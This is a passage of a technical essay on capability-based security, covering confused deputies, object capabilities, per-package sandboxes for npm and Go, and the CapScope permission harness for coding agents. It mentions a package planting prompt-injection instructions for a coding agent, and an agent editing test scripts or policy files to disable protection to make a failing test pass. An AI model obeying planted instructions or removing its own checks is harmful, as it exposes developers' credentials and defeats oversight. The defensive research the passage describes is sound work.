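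Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two names. The program opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes the program two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` needs no other access to do this job, although on an ordinary system it still has all of the user's access. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides that borrows Hardy's title, fixes the compiler the same way, with a small launcher that opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

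Capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved. They consider a program safe if, for each resource the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the attacker's code makes no difference to the resource's final contents
- the attacker could have written those contents directly

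Under capabilities, the compiler passes this test for its debugging output. A web server that copies a visitor's text into a database fails it. The server uses the correct reference for the correct purpose, but the visitor controls what it writes, as in an SQL injection attack. In another example, the attacker's input only determines which of two values the program writes.

To rule out all such attacks in their model, Rajani and colleagues had to keep trusted code from ever holding a sensitive reference, which they admit makes the language useless for almost any practical purpose. They suggest tracking where each value came from instead, which is somewhat slower. Their model also checks every value against a written policy, which most capability systems don't do, so it provides little evidence of how many harmless programs a real system would block. But the counterexamples apply to real systems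 too. If a coding agent holds only a reference to the project folder, a planted instruction can't make it read the developer's SSH keys, but could still make it write a harmful line into the project.

### Code that starts with nothing

In the object-capability model, which Miller, in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis from 2006, sets out in detail, a running program is a network of objects. Each object consists of code and the references it holds, and it can affect other objects only by sending messages along those references. An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

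- it held the reference when the system started
- it created the thing the reference points to
- its creator gave it the reference when creating it
- another object, which already had access to both, passed it the reference

Suppose the reporting tool loads the charting package with no references. The package can create new objects, but those can reach only what the package gives them. It can't guess or forge a reference. It can reach the disk only if code with access to both the package and the disk connects them. Two groups of objects with no path between them can never become connected, so a reviewer has to examine only the places where the tool and the package interact.

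This argument covers access but not knowledge. Miller treats numbers and text, even a private key, as plain data that anyone who can work them out may have. If the reporting tool includes the database password in the chart's text by mistake, the package can read the password, but it would still need a connection to use it or send it away. Miller also leaves out covert channels, such as signaling a secret by varying how long code takes to run.

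Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access to something, from authority, which also includes what a program can do indirectly. Suppose the tool gives the package a function that saves any text under any file name. The package still has no permission to use the disk, but it has the authority to overwrite the developer's files. A check of permissions alone would miss this.

No practical method can calculate exactly what authority a piece of code will eventually have, because that depends on how all the programs involved behave. Miller therefore uses upper bounds:

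*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*

*EA* is the authority the code will have, and *TA* is everything it might reach along any chain of references. *BA* is a tighter bound that accounts for how some trusted objects behave. If the database is outside *TA*, the package can never reach it. If the database is inside *TA* but outside *BA*, the package stays confined only if the objects in between behave correctly, so someone has to check their code.

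Few popular languages meet the model's conditions. Van Cutsem explains in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* that JavaScript meets two of them, since code can't forge references and functions can keep variables private. But any package can alter the built-in objects that all packages share, or change the functions of an object it receives. Every package also starts with access to powerful global objects. In Java, two objects with no references to each other can communicate through a shared static variable, which is the kind of common machinery that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

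### A writer for one folder

The charting package so far has returned an image and saved nothing. Suppose a different version insists on saving its own files. The reporting tool has an object, `outputFolder`, that can read, write and delete anything in one folder. Deriving a weaker capability from it is called attenuation:

```js
function makeChartWriter(outputFolder) {
  return harden({
    write(name, image) {
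      const file = String(name);
      if (!/^[a-z0-9-]+\.png$/.test(file)) throw new Error("bad name");
      outputFolder.writeFile(file, image);
    }
  });
}
```

The package receives the object that this function returns. The package can write images with simple names, but it can't read or delete anything, and the check on the name keeps it from using `../` to write outside the folder. It also can't access the private variable `outputFolder`. `harden`, from a secured version of JavaScript, makes the object unchangeable. The line with `String` prevents an attack in which the package passes an object that gives a harmless name during the check and a different one during the write.

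To make the access temporary, the tool can put a second object in front of the writer:

```js
function makeRevocable(writer) {
  let target = writer;
  return harden({
    writer: {
      write(name, image) { target.write(name, image); }
    },
    revoke() { target = null; }
  });
}
```

This is the caretaker pattern, which Redell described in 1974. The tool gives the package the inner `writer` and keeps `revoke`. After the tool calls `revoke`, the package still holds its reference, but the reference no longer works for the package or for anything the package passed it to.

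Wrapping can also add a rule, such as a limit on the number of files:

```js
function makeLimited(writer, max) {
  let left = max;
  return harden({
    write(name, image) {
      if (left === 0) throw new Error("limit reached");
      left -= 1;
      writer.write(name, image);
    }
  });
}

const limited = makeLimited(makeChartWriter(outputFolder), 12);
const access = makeRevocable(limited);
charts.saveAll(monthlyText, access.writer);
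access.revoke();
```

The package can now save up to twelve charts, and only until `saveAll` returns. The developer didn't need a new permission category from the language or the operating system. Each wrapper is an ordinary function that doesn't depend on the others, so developers can combine them freely.

Miller and Shapiro point out that the caretaker works only if the object behind it never exposes a direct reference to itself. If `write` returned `outputFolder`, for example, the package could keep the folder after the tool revoked the writer. A more elaborate pattern, the membrane, wraps every object that crosses the boundary in either direction. The Firefox browser uses membranes to separate websites from its own privileged code.

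### Operating systems and hardware

Hardy's company, Key Logic, developed KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs reached everything, including folders, through capabilities. The developers had feared that the capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage. Hardy reports that performance was excellent and that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several older mechanisms. But Hardy gives no figures and had a commercial interest in KeyKOS. Karger noted in a 1988 thesis that KeyKOS sometimes needed two calls and returns where another capability system needed one.

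Hardy believed that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That may be right as engineering, but existing programs expect to open files by name, so they need changes or a compatibility layer. In *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, Langley (2005) considered the earlier systems excellent but found their barrier to entry too high. Langley's own system used a Linux kernel and split large programs into processes that could communicate only through the capabilities they received.

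EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, combined capabilities with fast communication between programs. Researchers formally verified the mechanism that confines a program, but they had not verified the code that implemented it, so the proof couldn't rule out a programming mistake in the kernel. Shapiro (2004), who led the work, said in a talk that they weren't going to verify the code.

seL4, a small capability-based kernel, closed most of that gap. In 2009, its developers announced a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code did what their specification required. The proof took many person-years and exposed more than a hundred bugs, and it assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. seL4 has done best in embedded systems, where one team can design all the software around it. In a US military research programme, attackers who already controlled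 one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out into the rest.

Capsicum took the opposite approach to Hardy's and added capabilities to an existing Unix system, FreeBSD. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters a mode in which it can't open anything else by name. From then on it can use only the descriptors it holds or receives, and it can limit each one to certain operations. A download tool, for example, can keep ordinary access in one process and give the part that handles untrusted web data only the descriptors it needs.

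Capsicum's designers reported in 2010 that they needed about 100 lines of code to sandbox the Chromium browser, which already ran its parts in separate processes. The much smaller compression tool gzip needed about 400, because they first had to split it up. The amount of new code therefore depended less on a program's size than on whether it was already split into parts that could be sandboxed separately. FreeBSD still includes Capsicum, but the Linux developers never adopted it, which greatly limited its reach.

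CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer, a program's reference to a place in memory, carries limits on the memory it can reach and what the program can do there. The hardware checks those limits at every use and prevents programs from forging pointers. In a 2021 study, CHERI's developers adapted a desktop system of about six million lines of C and C++ and had to change only about 1,600 lines (0.026%). They estimated that CHERI would have mitigated about 74% of the past vulnerabilities they reviewed. The main obstacle is that CHERI needs new processors. The chip designer Arm has made a prototype, but ordinary laptops and servers don't support CHERI.

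None of these systems would separate the charting package from the database driver without further work. seL4 and Capsicum give capabilities to processes, so someone would have to move the package into its own process. CHERI can enforce boundaries within a process, but the Node.js runtime would have to be redesigned to put a boundary around each package. The study's 74% figure covers flaws such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A malicious package doesn't need such a flaw, because it can read the developer's keys through ordinary file functions.

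### Languages

Languages can draw boundaries much closer to individual packages. E, which Miller used to demonstrate the model, extends capabilities across several machines that don't trust one another. Miller's announcement of the thesis, *A dissertation on the rationale*, also presents CapDesk, a "virus-safe desktop" built in E. But E was a new language, so adopting it meant giving up most existing libraries. *PermRust* (Gehring, Rehms and Tschorsch, 2025) adds that programs in E run more slowly. It also notes that Pony, a later capability language, has few users and is hard to learn, largely because of its complex rules for keeping memory safe.

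Joe-E was designed to avoid this problem by restricting an existing language. It is a subset of Java in which, for example, every static variable must be constant and hold only unchangeable data. Programmers could keep their usual tools, and a checker rejected code that broke the rules. But most existing Java libraries were not written to follow those rules, standard Java functions that open files by name had to be blocked, and Joe-E remained a research language.

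Google's Caja let a web page embed scripts from strangers by replacing the browser's powerful objects with restricted versions, a process called taming. According to Van Cutsem, an attempt to standardize its core features for JavaScript stalled. Google archived Caja in 2021, acknowledging that it had not kept up with research on web security and that people had reported several vulnerabilities. This shows how much maintenance taming takes, because each new browser feature can offer a way around the restrictions. The work on Caja led to Hardened JavaScript, which can limit individual packages.

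Miller (2018) argues in *POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident* that least authority for JavaScript libraries would have stopped the attack on the Copay wallet. This is plausible, but the malicious package altered another package's files while Copay's developers were building the app. Restrictions that applied only inside the finished app would not have prevented that, although they might have kept the altered code from sending out the wallet's keys.

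Capability patterns have spread further than capability languages. Van Cutsem lists Firefox, Salesforce, the design tool Figma and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask among the products that use these patterns. Most of these products run code from websites or other developers next to valuable data, so their makers have an obvious reason to put effort into restricting that code. Adding a charting package carries much the same risk as running a stranger's plug-in, but developers usually don't think of it that way.

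Capability systems that worked with existing software spread somewhat further than those that needed a new language, operating system or processor, which stayed in niches. This suggests that adoption depended largely on how much users had to replace. Social factors may also have played a part. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes some of the resistance to academic tribalism, engineers' wariness of novelty and people's dislike of being told they are doing everything wrong.

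### Java's Security Manager

Java limited untrusted code differently. Its Security Manager, introduced in the 1990s, was originally meant for applets, small programs that web pages ran in the browser. A policy granted permissions to code according to its origin. When a program tried to open a file, Java examined the call stack, the chain of function calls that led to that point. Normally, all the code in the chain needed permission, but trusted code could exempt the callers above it from the check for a particular operation.

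This check would have stopped a charting library without file permission from reading a key, even inside a reporting tool that had the permission. But the call stack shows only functions that are still running. If the library returns a file name and the tool then opens that file, the library is no longer on the stack, so the check passes. This is Hardy's problem again, because the tool uses its own permission to open a file that the library chose.

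A widely cited 1997 paper on Java security by Wallach and colleagues found a "fundamental flaw" in unmodified capabilities. Two programs that can exchange references can share their access without the system's approval, so every holder of a capability must be trusted to guard it. Miller and colleagues reply that the two programs first need a way to communicate, which a capability system can withhold.

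Java's maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in 2025. They gave several reasons:

- Browsers had stopped running applets, and few people used the Security Manager to protect servers.
- Administrators had to grant every permission that any part of an application might need, and a missing one could stop the program.
- Library developers had to work out and document which permissions their code required, and most didn't.
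- The checks slowed programs down.
- More than a thousand methods in Java's own libraries contained permission checks, which the maintainers had to keep correct in every release.

Some of these problems came from Java's design. A function that receives an open file doesn't need a policy entry for it, and Java wouldn't have to search the stack when the function uses the file. But even with capabilities, someone still has to decide what each library needs and pass it along. The Security Manager shows that people may abandon even a built-in mechanism if that work is too tedious.

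### Confinement and revocation

One long-standing objection, which goes back to a short 1984 paper by Boebert, is that capability systems can't confine a program, because anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. Boebert imagined a secret level and a public level, where secret programs may read public data but must not write it. A public program stores its write capability for public data where a secret program can read it. The secret program then picks up the capability and uses it to leak secrets.

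Boebert's argument works if programs can copy capabilities like ordinary data. According to Miller and colleagues, nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program allowed to read data from the public level can't obtain capabilities there. Researchers proved in 2000 that this separation is enough to enforce the rule. Boebert later called the 1984 paper no more than an "offhand remark".

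KeyKOS confined programs with factories, which Miller and Shapiro explain with the example of a pocket calculator. You can safely enter your finances into a calculator you don't trust if you can see that no wires come out of it. In the same way, a factory takes only code from the supplier and lets the customer provide every reference that the running program starts with. This suits packages because a package's publisher supplies only code. It wouldn't work for a charting service that the publisher runs on its own server, because the customer couldn't tell what the service was already connected to.

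The caretaker largely answers another objection, that no one can take back a capability. The package keeps its reference, but the caretaker can make that reference useless, which is normally enough. In Karp and Miller's 2026 discussion, *Comparing capability systems*, Karp called caretakers an option for any capability system. A caretaker has to be in place from the start, because the tool can't add one after handing over `outputFolder` directly. Revocation also can't retrieve data that the package has already copied.

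Caretakers also make break-ins harder to investigate. After a break-in, a security officer wants a list of everyone who had access to the stolen file. Karger and Herbert proposed building this list from the capabilities that point to the file, but a program that uses a caretaker doesn't hold such a capability, so the list would omit it. In *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, Gligor proposed having the operating system record every copy of a capability in a graph that programs can't reach. This would help with review and revocation, but the system would have to store the graph and keep it up to date. Even then, the officer would have to read a caretaker's code to learn what it let through.

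In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a cryptography mailing list thread named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with a new extension to the model. The complaint is unfair about revocation, because the caretaker is ordinary code that Miller and Shapiro build using only the 1966 design. In the same thread, Meijer (2015) quotes Peter Gutmann's harsher complaint that theoretical solutions don't necessarily work in practice. KeyKOS and EROS are good evidence that confinement and revocation do work in practice, but neither system had to support anything like the millions of packages in npm.

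### The burden of rewriting code

The objection about rewriting code is harder to answer, and *Capability Myths Demolished* doesn't address it. The figures for CHERI and Capsicum show that very few lines may need to change, but both systems kept most of the existing interfaces. Separating packages changes how they get access. Gehring and colleagues found that in Rust, every library function that reads or writes a file would have to accept a token proving that its caller has permission, and so would every function that calls it. The standard library would also have to change. The compiler could check the tokens and then remove them, so programs would run no slower but would take longer to compile. Libraries that use Rust's "unsafe" features could bypass the system.

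A charting package that only turns text into an image may need no rewriting. If it also loads a font from disk, its developer could let the caller supply the font instead. The work grows when a package reads its own configuration, looks up environment variables or starts other programs from deep within its code. Each of these actions needs a new parameter, and every package that calls the original one must pass that parameter along.

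## Can each package be given its own permissions?

Several systems can restrict individual packages within one program, most of them without changing the packages' code. They control which global variables a package can see, which modules it can import or which system calls it can make. This approach makes most of them imprecise. For example, they can let a package use files, but they can't limit it to writing images in one folder.

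### Flags that cover the whole program

Deno, an alternative to Node.js, gives a program no access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs unless the user allows it. The user can limit file access to certain folders and network access to certain hosts. Node.js can impose similar restrictions, but a program has full access until someone turns them on.

Both sets of flags apply to a process as a whole. Neither system distinguishes between a program's dependencies (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025, *NodeShield*). However, a Deno program can give fewer permissions to a worker, which is a separate thread that exchanges messages with the main program. This would suit a package that turns text into an image, but a developer would have to write the code that passes the messages.

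Node.js used to offer permissions that came closer to per-package control. The documentation for Node.js 20 lists module-based permissions, which could control the files or URLs available to third-party dependencies. The documentation for Node.js 22 lists only permissions for the whole process. The Node.js project compares these to a "seat belt" for trusted code and warns that they do not protect against malicious code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-21711* describes a flaw in the Node.js 25 permissions that let code without network permission open local connection points and communicate with other programs on the same machine.

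### A separate environment for each package

Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, fixes the weaknesses that keep ordinary JavaScript from being a capability system. It freezes the built-in objects that all packages share and removes powerful global variables. It can then load code into compartments, each with its own global variables. Code in a compartment can affect the outside world only through objects passed to it, so the one-folder writer from the previous section would work as intended. Endo, a modified version of Node.js, brought these features to servers, according to Van Cutsem.

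Few developers would set up a compartment by hand for each of several hundred packages. LavaMoat, a tool from the makers of the MetaMask wallet, does this automatically and applies a policy file. For the charting package, the policy might look like this:

```json
{
  "resources": {
    "chart-package": {
      "globals": { "console": true },
      "packages": { "chart-package>text-layout": true }
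    }
  }
}
```

The package may print messages and use one dependency. If the package tries to import `fs`, the Node.js module for files, LavaMoat blocks the import with an error that names both the package and the module.

LavaMoat can generate the policy by scanning the code, and LavaMoat for Node.js has an option that generates a policy and immediately runs the program with it. Automatic generation makes LavaMoat easy to adopt in a project whose packages are still clean, but it is risky for a new package because the scan grants whatever permissions the code appears to use, even if the code is malicious.

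The boundary between compartments isn't perfect either. *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, a guide from the security company OtterSec, recommends LavaMoat and says that malware in a dependency "cannot compromise the application". That is too strong, since OtterSec (2024) had already reported various ways to bypass LavaMoat's protections.

### Checking what a package imports

Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, took a simpler approach. Their system has four permissions. Three cover the network, the file system and other processes. The fourth, "all", is for packages that generate code while running or alter built-in objects, since such packages could get around the other limits. If *P*(*A*) is the set of permissions that package *A* has, then *A* may import package *B* only if

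*P*(*B*) ⊆ *P*(*A*).

A charting package without file access therefore can't import a font loader that has it. This also makes review simpler, because a package's dependencies can't have any permission that the package itself lacks. To enforce the rule, Ferreira and colleagues wrapped the Node.js import function in a permission check and added checks on a few properties that code could use to reach an unguarded import.

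They also estimated what permissions 604,159 npm packages needed in February 2018. About 32% needed none, while 59% needed "all", most of them only because a dependency did. The scan overestimated some packages' needs. In a manual check of 30 packages, it had wrongly assigned "all" to seven. Even so, the results suggest that many packages could break under Hardened JavaScript, which freezes built-in objects. About 22% of packages needed "all" directly, mostly because they seemed to alter those objects.

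NodeShield builds on this work and uses seven permissions: files, network, commands, native code, generated code, cryptography and system information such as environment variables. It starts from a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's packages and their dependencies. It then makes a copy of the project in which every source file runs in its own context, with only the permitted global variables and an import function that checks the list.

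The list matters because malware sometimes uses packages it hasn't declared. A malicious release of `rate-map`, a package that converts numbers from one range to another, secretly located the package `dl-tar` and used the file system to rewrite it. NodeShield would have stopped both steps, because `rate-map` had not declared `dl-tar` or previously used the file system.

### Tracing a system call back to a package

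Go programs pose a different problem, because the compiler combines all their packages into a single file of machine code. When such a program opens a file, the operating system can identify the process but not the package responsible. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) identifies the package from the call stack. A small program in the Linux kernel records each system call together with the chain of functions that led to it. GoLeash skips the functions from Go's standard library and attributes the call to the nearest other package in the chain.

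GoLeash first records what each package does while the application runs normally, using 17 categories such as reading files or connecting to other machines. Once a developer approves this record as the policy, any new combination of package, category and call chain is a violation, and GoLeash can log it or kill the process. GoLeash analyses system calls outside the kernel, after the kernel has reported them, so the first forbidden call may finish before the process is killed.

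Capslock, a tool from Google, examines Go code without running it. It finds which standard library functions each package could call, directly or indirectly, and reports the kinds of access those calls would involve. Capslock doesn't block anything, but an agent or reviewer could check its report before running a package.

The two methods miss different things. Cesarano and colleagues planted data-stealing code in the packages of Kubernetes, a large system for managing containers. Of the 159 packages that both tools could analyse, GoLeash flagged the code in all 159 and Capslock in 102. Capslock's categories are broader, so the planted code more often fell within what a package already seemed to do. But GoLeash can't check code that doesn't run, and another 721 packages never ran during the test. Capslock could examine those, and it flagged the code in 469 of them.

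### Tokens and components

PermRust requires a token from any Rust function that uses files. Gehring and colleagues chose tokens over full object capabilities because tokens disrupt ordinary Rust programming less. But a token permits a kind of operation, such as reading, without naming a file, so it can't limit a package to one folder. They haven't evaluated PermRust. Because malicious code can forge a token with Rust's "unsafe" features, they suggest it mainly for badly designed libraries that access resources unexpectedly.

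WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, is a stricter starting point. Its instructions can only compute and use the module's own memory, so the code needs imported functions to do anything else. A WebAssembly component lists its imports, and the program that loads it controls which ones it gets. A charting component could offer one function that turns text into an image, and import nothing. Anyone could then confirm, before running it, that it can't access the disk. If it had to save its own files, the loading program could supply a handle to one open folder. However, most npm packages are JavaScript written for Node.js, so someone would have to port the package or bundle it with a JavaScript engine.

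### Capabilities and labels

Many of these systems use the word "capability", but few of them are true capability systems.

| System | What one permission covers | Capability system? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened JavaScript, Endo | Any object the caller chooses to pass | Yes |
| WebAssembly components | The functions and handles the host supplies | Yes, between components |
| LavaMoat | A global variable, a module or part of one, or another package | Partly: it runs on Hardened JavaScript, but the policy works by name |
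| PermRust | A kind of operation | Partly: safe code can't forge a token, but the token names no resource |
| Ferreira and colleagues' system | One of 4 categories | No |
| NodeShield | One of 7 categories | No |
| GoLeash | One of 17 categories, along known call chains | No |
| Capslock | A category, in a report | No |
| Deno and Node.js flags | A category, sometimes limited to certain folders or hosts, for the whole process | No |

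The difference is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. Both NodeShield and the system by Ferreira and colleagues let a package use any object its caller passes to it. The reporting tool could therefore deny the charting package all file access and still pass it the one-folder writer. But NodeShield leaves the built-in objects open to tampering, so the writer would be less secure with NodeShield than under Hardened JavaScript.

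Any system of categories also has to handle confused deputies, because a package without file access might use a dependency to read a file. Ferreira and colleagues forbid importing such a dependency. NodeShield allows it, but shows the reviewer the package's permissions combined with those of all its direct and indirect dependencies. GoLeash checks the whole call chain, which catches a package that calls the dependency directly. But like Java's old Security Manager, it misses packages that have already returned.

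### Would least authority have stopped event-stream?

Soon after the attack on the Copay wallet, Miller's company Agoric called it "entirely preventable". Two research groups have since replayed it.

Ferreira and colleagues gave the malicious code the same permissions as the previous release, which needed none, and report that their system contained the attack. They describe the replay as installing the package, but the real attack had no install script and decrypted its main code only inside Copay's build. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because it is unclear how much of the malware ran.

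The replay by Cornelissen and Balliu is more convincing, because they ran `npm-run-all`, the build tool through which Copay received the malware, under NodeShield. With the clean `event-stream`, the tool worked normally. With the malicious version, NodeShield's automatic scan gave the new dependency, `flatmap-stream`, access only to system information, because that was all its visible code seemed to use. The hidden code also needed cryptography, files and the network, so NodeShield blocked it.

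Disguising the code therefore worked against the attacker. If the code had been readable, the scan would have granted it every permission it needed, and only a person could have stopped the attack. That person would have had a good clue, because `ps-tree`, which only lists a process's children, would suddenly have needed network and cryptography access through its dependencies.

So the claim holds for the attack as it happened, provided the restrictions covered Copay's build tools. Neither replay tested the system Miller had in mind, an early form of Hardened JavaScript, but that system would probably have blocked the same imports.

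In reply to Miller's post, the developer Andrea Giammarchi compared per-package permissions to those of Android apps. An app keeps its file access when it changes hands, and the new owner can use that access for something else. Giammarchi is right that packages have the same problem. An attacker facing such restrictions could have tried to take over `ps-tree` instead, which presumably has to run a system command to list processes, and a package that can run commands can do almost anything. Giammarchi also said that most Node.js modules need the file system, so least authority would help only if it covered particular folders. This is exaggerated, since Ferreira and colleagues found that only 16% of npm packages used the file system directly.

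### Results against other attacks

Cornelissen and Balliu assume that the attacker controls any number of the packages in a server program, but that Node.js, npm and the list of dependencies can be trusted. Under these conditions, NodeShield could stop 66 of 67 known malicious samples from 46 packages. It missed `node-ipc`, whose earlier, harmless version already used files and the network.

Nine of the 46 packages were existing ones that had turned malicious, and NodeShield stopped eight of those attacks by holding the new version to the old version's permissions. The other 37 had no harmless earlier version to compare. For some of these, the automatic scan granted the malware the permissions it needed, and Cornelissen and Balliu counted the attack as preventable if a reviewer could have removed them. The 98.5% success rate therefore depends partly on a reviewer noticing the problem. An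 agent that adds an unfamiliar package would also rely on that reviewer, because it has no earlier version it knows to be harmless. Cornelissen and Balliu tested only five of the 1,594 install-time attacks they had collected, because each needed manual setup, and they recommend other tools for install scripts.

NodeShield was also tested against 29 known techniques for breaking out of JavaScript sandboxes. All failed except two, which only tampered with shared built-in objects. NodeShield doesn't try to prevent such tampering, but a malicious package might use it to change how the database driver behaves.

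The amount of review depends on whether a project updates packages or adds them. In the histories of six server projects, changes that updated dependencies brought an average of 0 to 0.67 new permissions to review, depending on the project. With new packages included, the average ranged from 0.67 to 12.81. Ferreira and colleagues found that only 27 of 5,042 updates in one year needed more permissions than the version before. A request for new permissions in a routine update is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't help when a package is first installed.

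NodeShield added less than 1 millisecond to each server request. Start-up time matters more for a coding agent, which repeatedly starts programs to run tests. The test runner `mocha` took 194 milliseconds to start instead of 140, and the web framework `sails` took 1.37 seconds instead of 0.26. Memory use on the servers rose by 43% to 251%. Of the 86 packages and applications tested, 83 worked under NodeShield. In a further test of 24 harmless applications, 18 of 405 recorded accesses were false alarms. That test ran only about 15% of the applications' code, so everyday use would probably produce more false alarms.

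GoLeash is designed to defend against trusted packages that turn malicious and misbehave in production. Because no public collection of malicious Go packages exists, Cesarano and colleagues wrote five malicious behaviours modelled on real attacks, such as stealing configuration data or opening a remote shell. They planted each one in every package that five large applications actually used, creating 3,265 test cases. GoLeash identified 98% of these cases on average across the five applications.

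For comparison, the researchers pooled the permissions of all packages into one policy for the whole application, much as an ordinary sandbox does. This identified only 32%. It caught just two of the five behaviours, because those two used a rare category of system call that some of the applications never needed. The other three did only what some package in the application was already allowed to do. This is the best measurement so far of what a sandbox misses by treating all packages alike, though the exact gap depends on which behaviours the researchers chose.

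GoLeash increased the processor time per request by 1.3% to 5.1%. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested the policy on the same workload they had used to write it, so the test included no new behavior. An application that does something unusual once a month might well set off a false alarm.

### What still gets through

A chart package that draws its images with `canvas` needs permission to load native code, which is machine code that runs outside JavaScript and can bypass the limits that NodeShield or LavaMoat places on the package. The developer would do better to pick a package that uses only JavaScript to produce SVG, a text-based image format. GoLeash handles native code better, because that code still needs the kernel to open files and connections. When Cesarano and colleagues hid two of the malicious behaviours in C code, GoLeash identified 92% and 94% of the cases on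 average.

A package that is allowed to run commands can also escape NodeShield's restrictions by starting a new process. GoLeash monitors the new process, but with one policy for the whole program. Cornelissen and Balliu mention research systems that fill parts of these gaps, such as BinWrap for native add-ons and Cage4Deno for subprocesses. A developer who wanted complete coverage would have to combine several prototypes.

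A package can also misuse the access it legitimately has. The reporting tool's database driver needs the network, and under NodeShield that permission covers every address on the internet. A hijacked driver could copy the customer records to an attacker's server without breaking any rule. With an object capability, the tool could give the driver a single connection to the right database. The driver could still damage or falsify the data there, but it couldn't send the data elsewhere unless another part of the program helped. Cesarano and colleagues suggest that GoLeash could eventually also check each connection's destination.

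Finally, none of these systems checks whether what a package returns is safe. An SVG image can contain a script that runs when a colleague opens the file in a browser, outside the restricted process. The policy shown earlier also lets the charting package print messages. That is one of the least harmful permissions in an ordinary program, but the package could use those messages for prompt injection against a coding agent that has a shell and perhaps the developer's credentials.

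### Tests and builds

Cesarano and colleagues exclude attacks that run through tests, code generators, Makefiles and other build tools, reasoning that these mainly endanger developers' machines. A coding agent runs packages on such machines, mostly during tests and builds. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about the risk to the agent's own environment, although GoLeash could still protect the live service that later runs the same packages.

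NodeShield and LavaMoat could cover the tests, and the replay of the Copay attack shows that NodeShield can work in a build tool. But a developer has to set them up. NodeShield protects the copy it makes of a project, and LavaMoat protects programs that start through its own launcher. If the agent types `npm test` and the project's test script starts Node.js in the usual way, the charting package can reach everything the process can. An agent that can edit the test script or the policy file can also remove the protection, perhaps just to fix a failing test.

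Setting up this protection is becoming more worthwhile. NodeSource and Van Cutsem both expect that, as package managers stop running install scripts, attackers will instead have their code run when a program loads the package.

### Who uses these systems?

LavaMoat is the only per-package system for Node.js described here with clear signs of use outside research. The MetaMask wallet uses it to help contain Snaps, which are extensions written by other developers. OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps* describes it as one of several layers of containment, along with a separate browser frame and Hardened JavaScript.

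LavaMoat's download figures are modest. Socket's *lavamoat-browserify* page showed 25,761 downloads a week in April 2026 for the version that protects code in web pages. Pkg Stats' *@lavamoat/react-native-lockdown* page listed 348,111 downloads of the version for mobile apps in June, but did not say over what period. By comparison, axios has over 100 million downloads a week. Automated builds inflate all these counts, and neither LavaMoat figure covers the Node.js version that the reporting tool would need.

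NodeShield, GoLeash and PermRust are research prototypes. The software that Ferreira and colleagues released no longer worked when Cornelissen and Balliu wanted to compare it with their own. A developer who wanted to restrict the charting package today would probably use LavaMoat, or run the package in a separate process inside an ordinary sandbox.

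## Can an agent's own actions be limited to what its task needs?

A charting package that can only print messages may still cause harm if a coding agent obeys one of them. Several research groups have therefore tried to limit what the agent can do, so that a planted instruction has little effect even when the model follows it.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, a set of checks for the harness of a coding agent. It suits agents that divide their work. An orchestrator plans the task and hands parts of it to sub-agents, each of which is a separate model session. CapScope works in four steps:

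1. Before the harness loads anything from the project, it asks a language model which files and commands the task will need. The model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders.
2. Ordinary code checks the answer, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it. The orchestrator gets its own permissions within that ceiling, which may allow it only to read.
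3. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the sub-agent's role requires, then drops everything the ceiling doesn't cover.
4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it, and blocks the call if none of them covers it.

The agents start reading the project only after the second step, when a planted instruction can no longer change the ceiling.

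Each permission combines an effect (read, write or execute) with a scope. A file permission's scope is a file or folder. A command permission's scope is a list of approved prefixes, so permission to run `pytest`, a Python test tool, also covers `pytest tests/test_auth.py`. The harness checks each part of a compound command separately, so an attacker can't run an unapproved command by adding it after a semicolon. CapScope blocks anything not listed, except some commands for reading and searching, whereas the denylists that Chen and Lin tested block only what is listed.

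Bouras and colleagues express the design as three rules. Let *D* be the ceiling and *S* the permissions of one agent.

- Mint sets the ceiling: *D* = *P*(request, file names), where *P* is the procedure in the first two steps.
- Derive gives a sub-agent the part of the proposed permissions *C*′ that the ceiling covers: *S* = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ≤ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}. Here *c*′ ≤ *c* means that both have the same effect and that the scope of *c*′ is no wider.
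- Invoke runs a tool call only if *S* contains a permission whose effect matches the tool and whose scope includes the call's arguments.

Only Mint creates permissions, and Derive can only narrow, or attenuate, existing ones. A user can approve an extra permission during the task, which counts as a new Mint, but the researchers turned this option off in their tests.

Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope is not a capability system in the strict sense. The agent still names a file in plain text, and the harness looks up the name in a table. The main improvement over an ordinary permission list is that each agent has its own table.

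### The test runner and the signing key

In the researchers' example, a developer asks for a fix to login code whose tests are failing. The ceiling lets agents read the whole project, write in the `src` folder, and run `pytest` and a type checker. The orchestrator assigns the testing to a runner, which may read the `tests` folder and run `pytest`. It later assigns the repair to a patcher, which may write in `src`.

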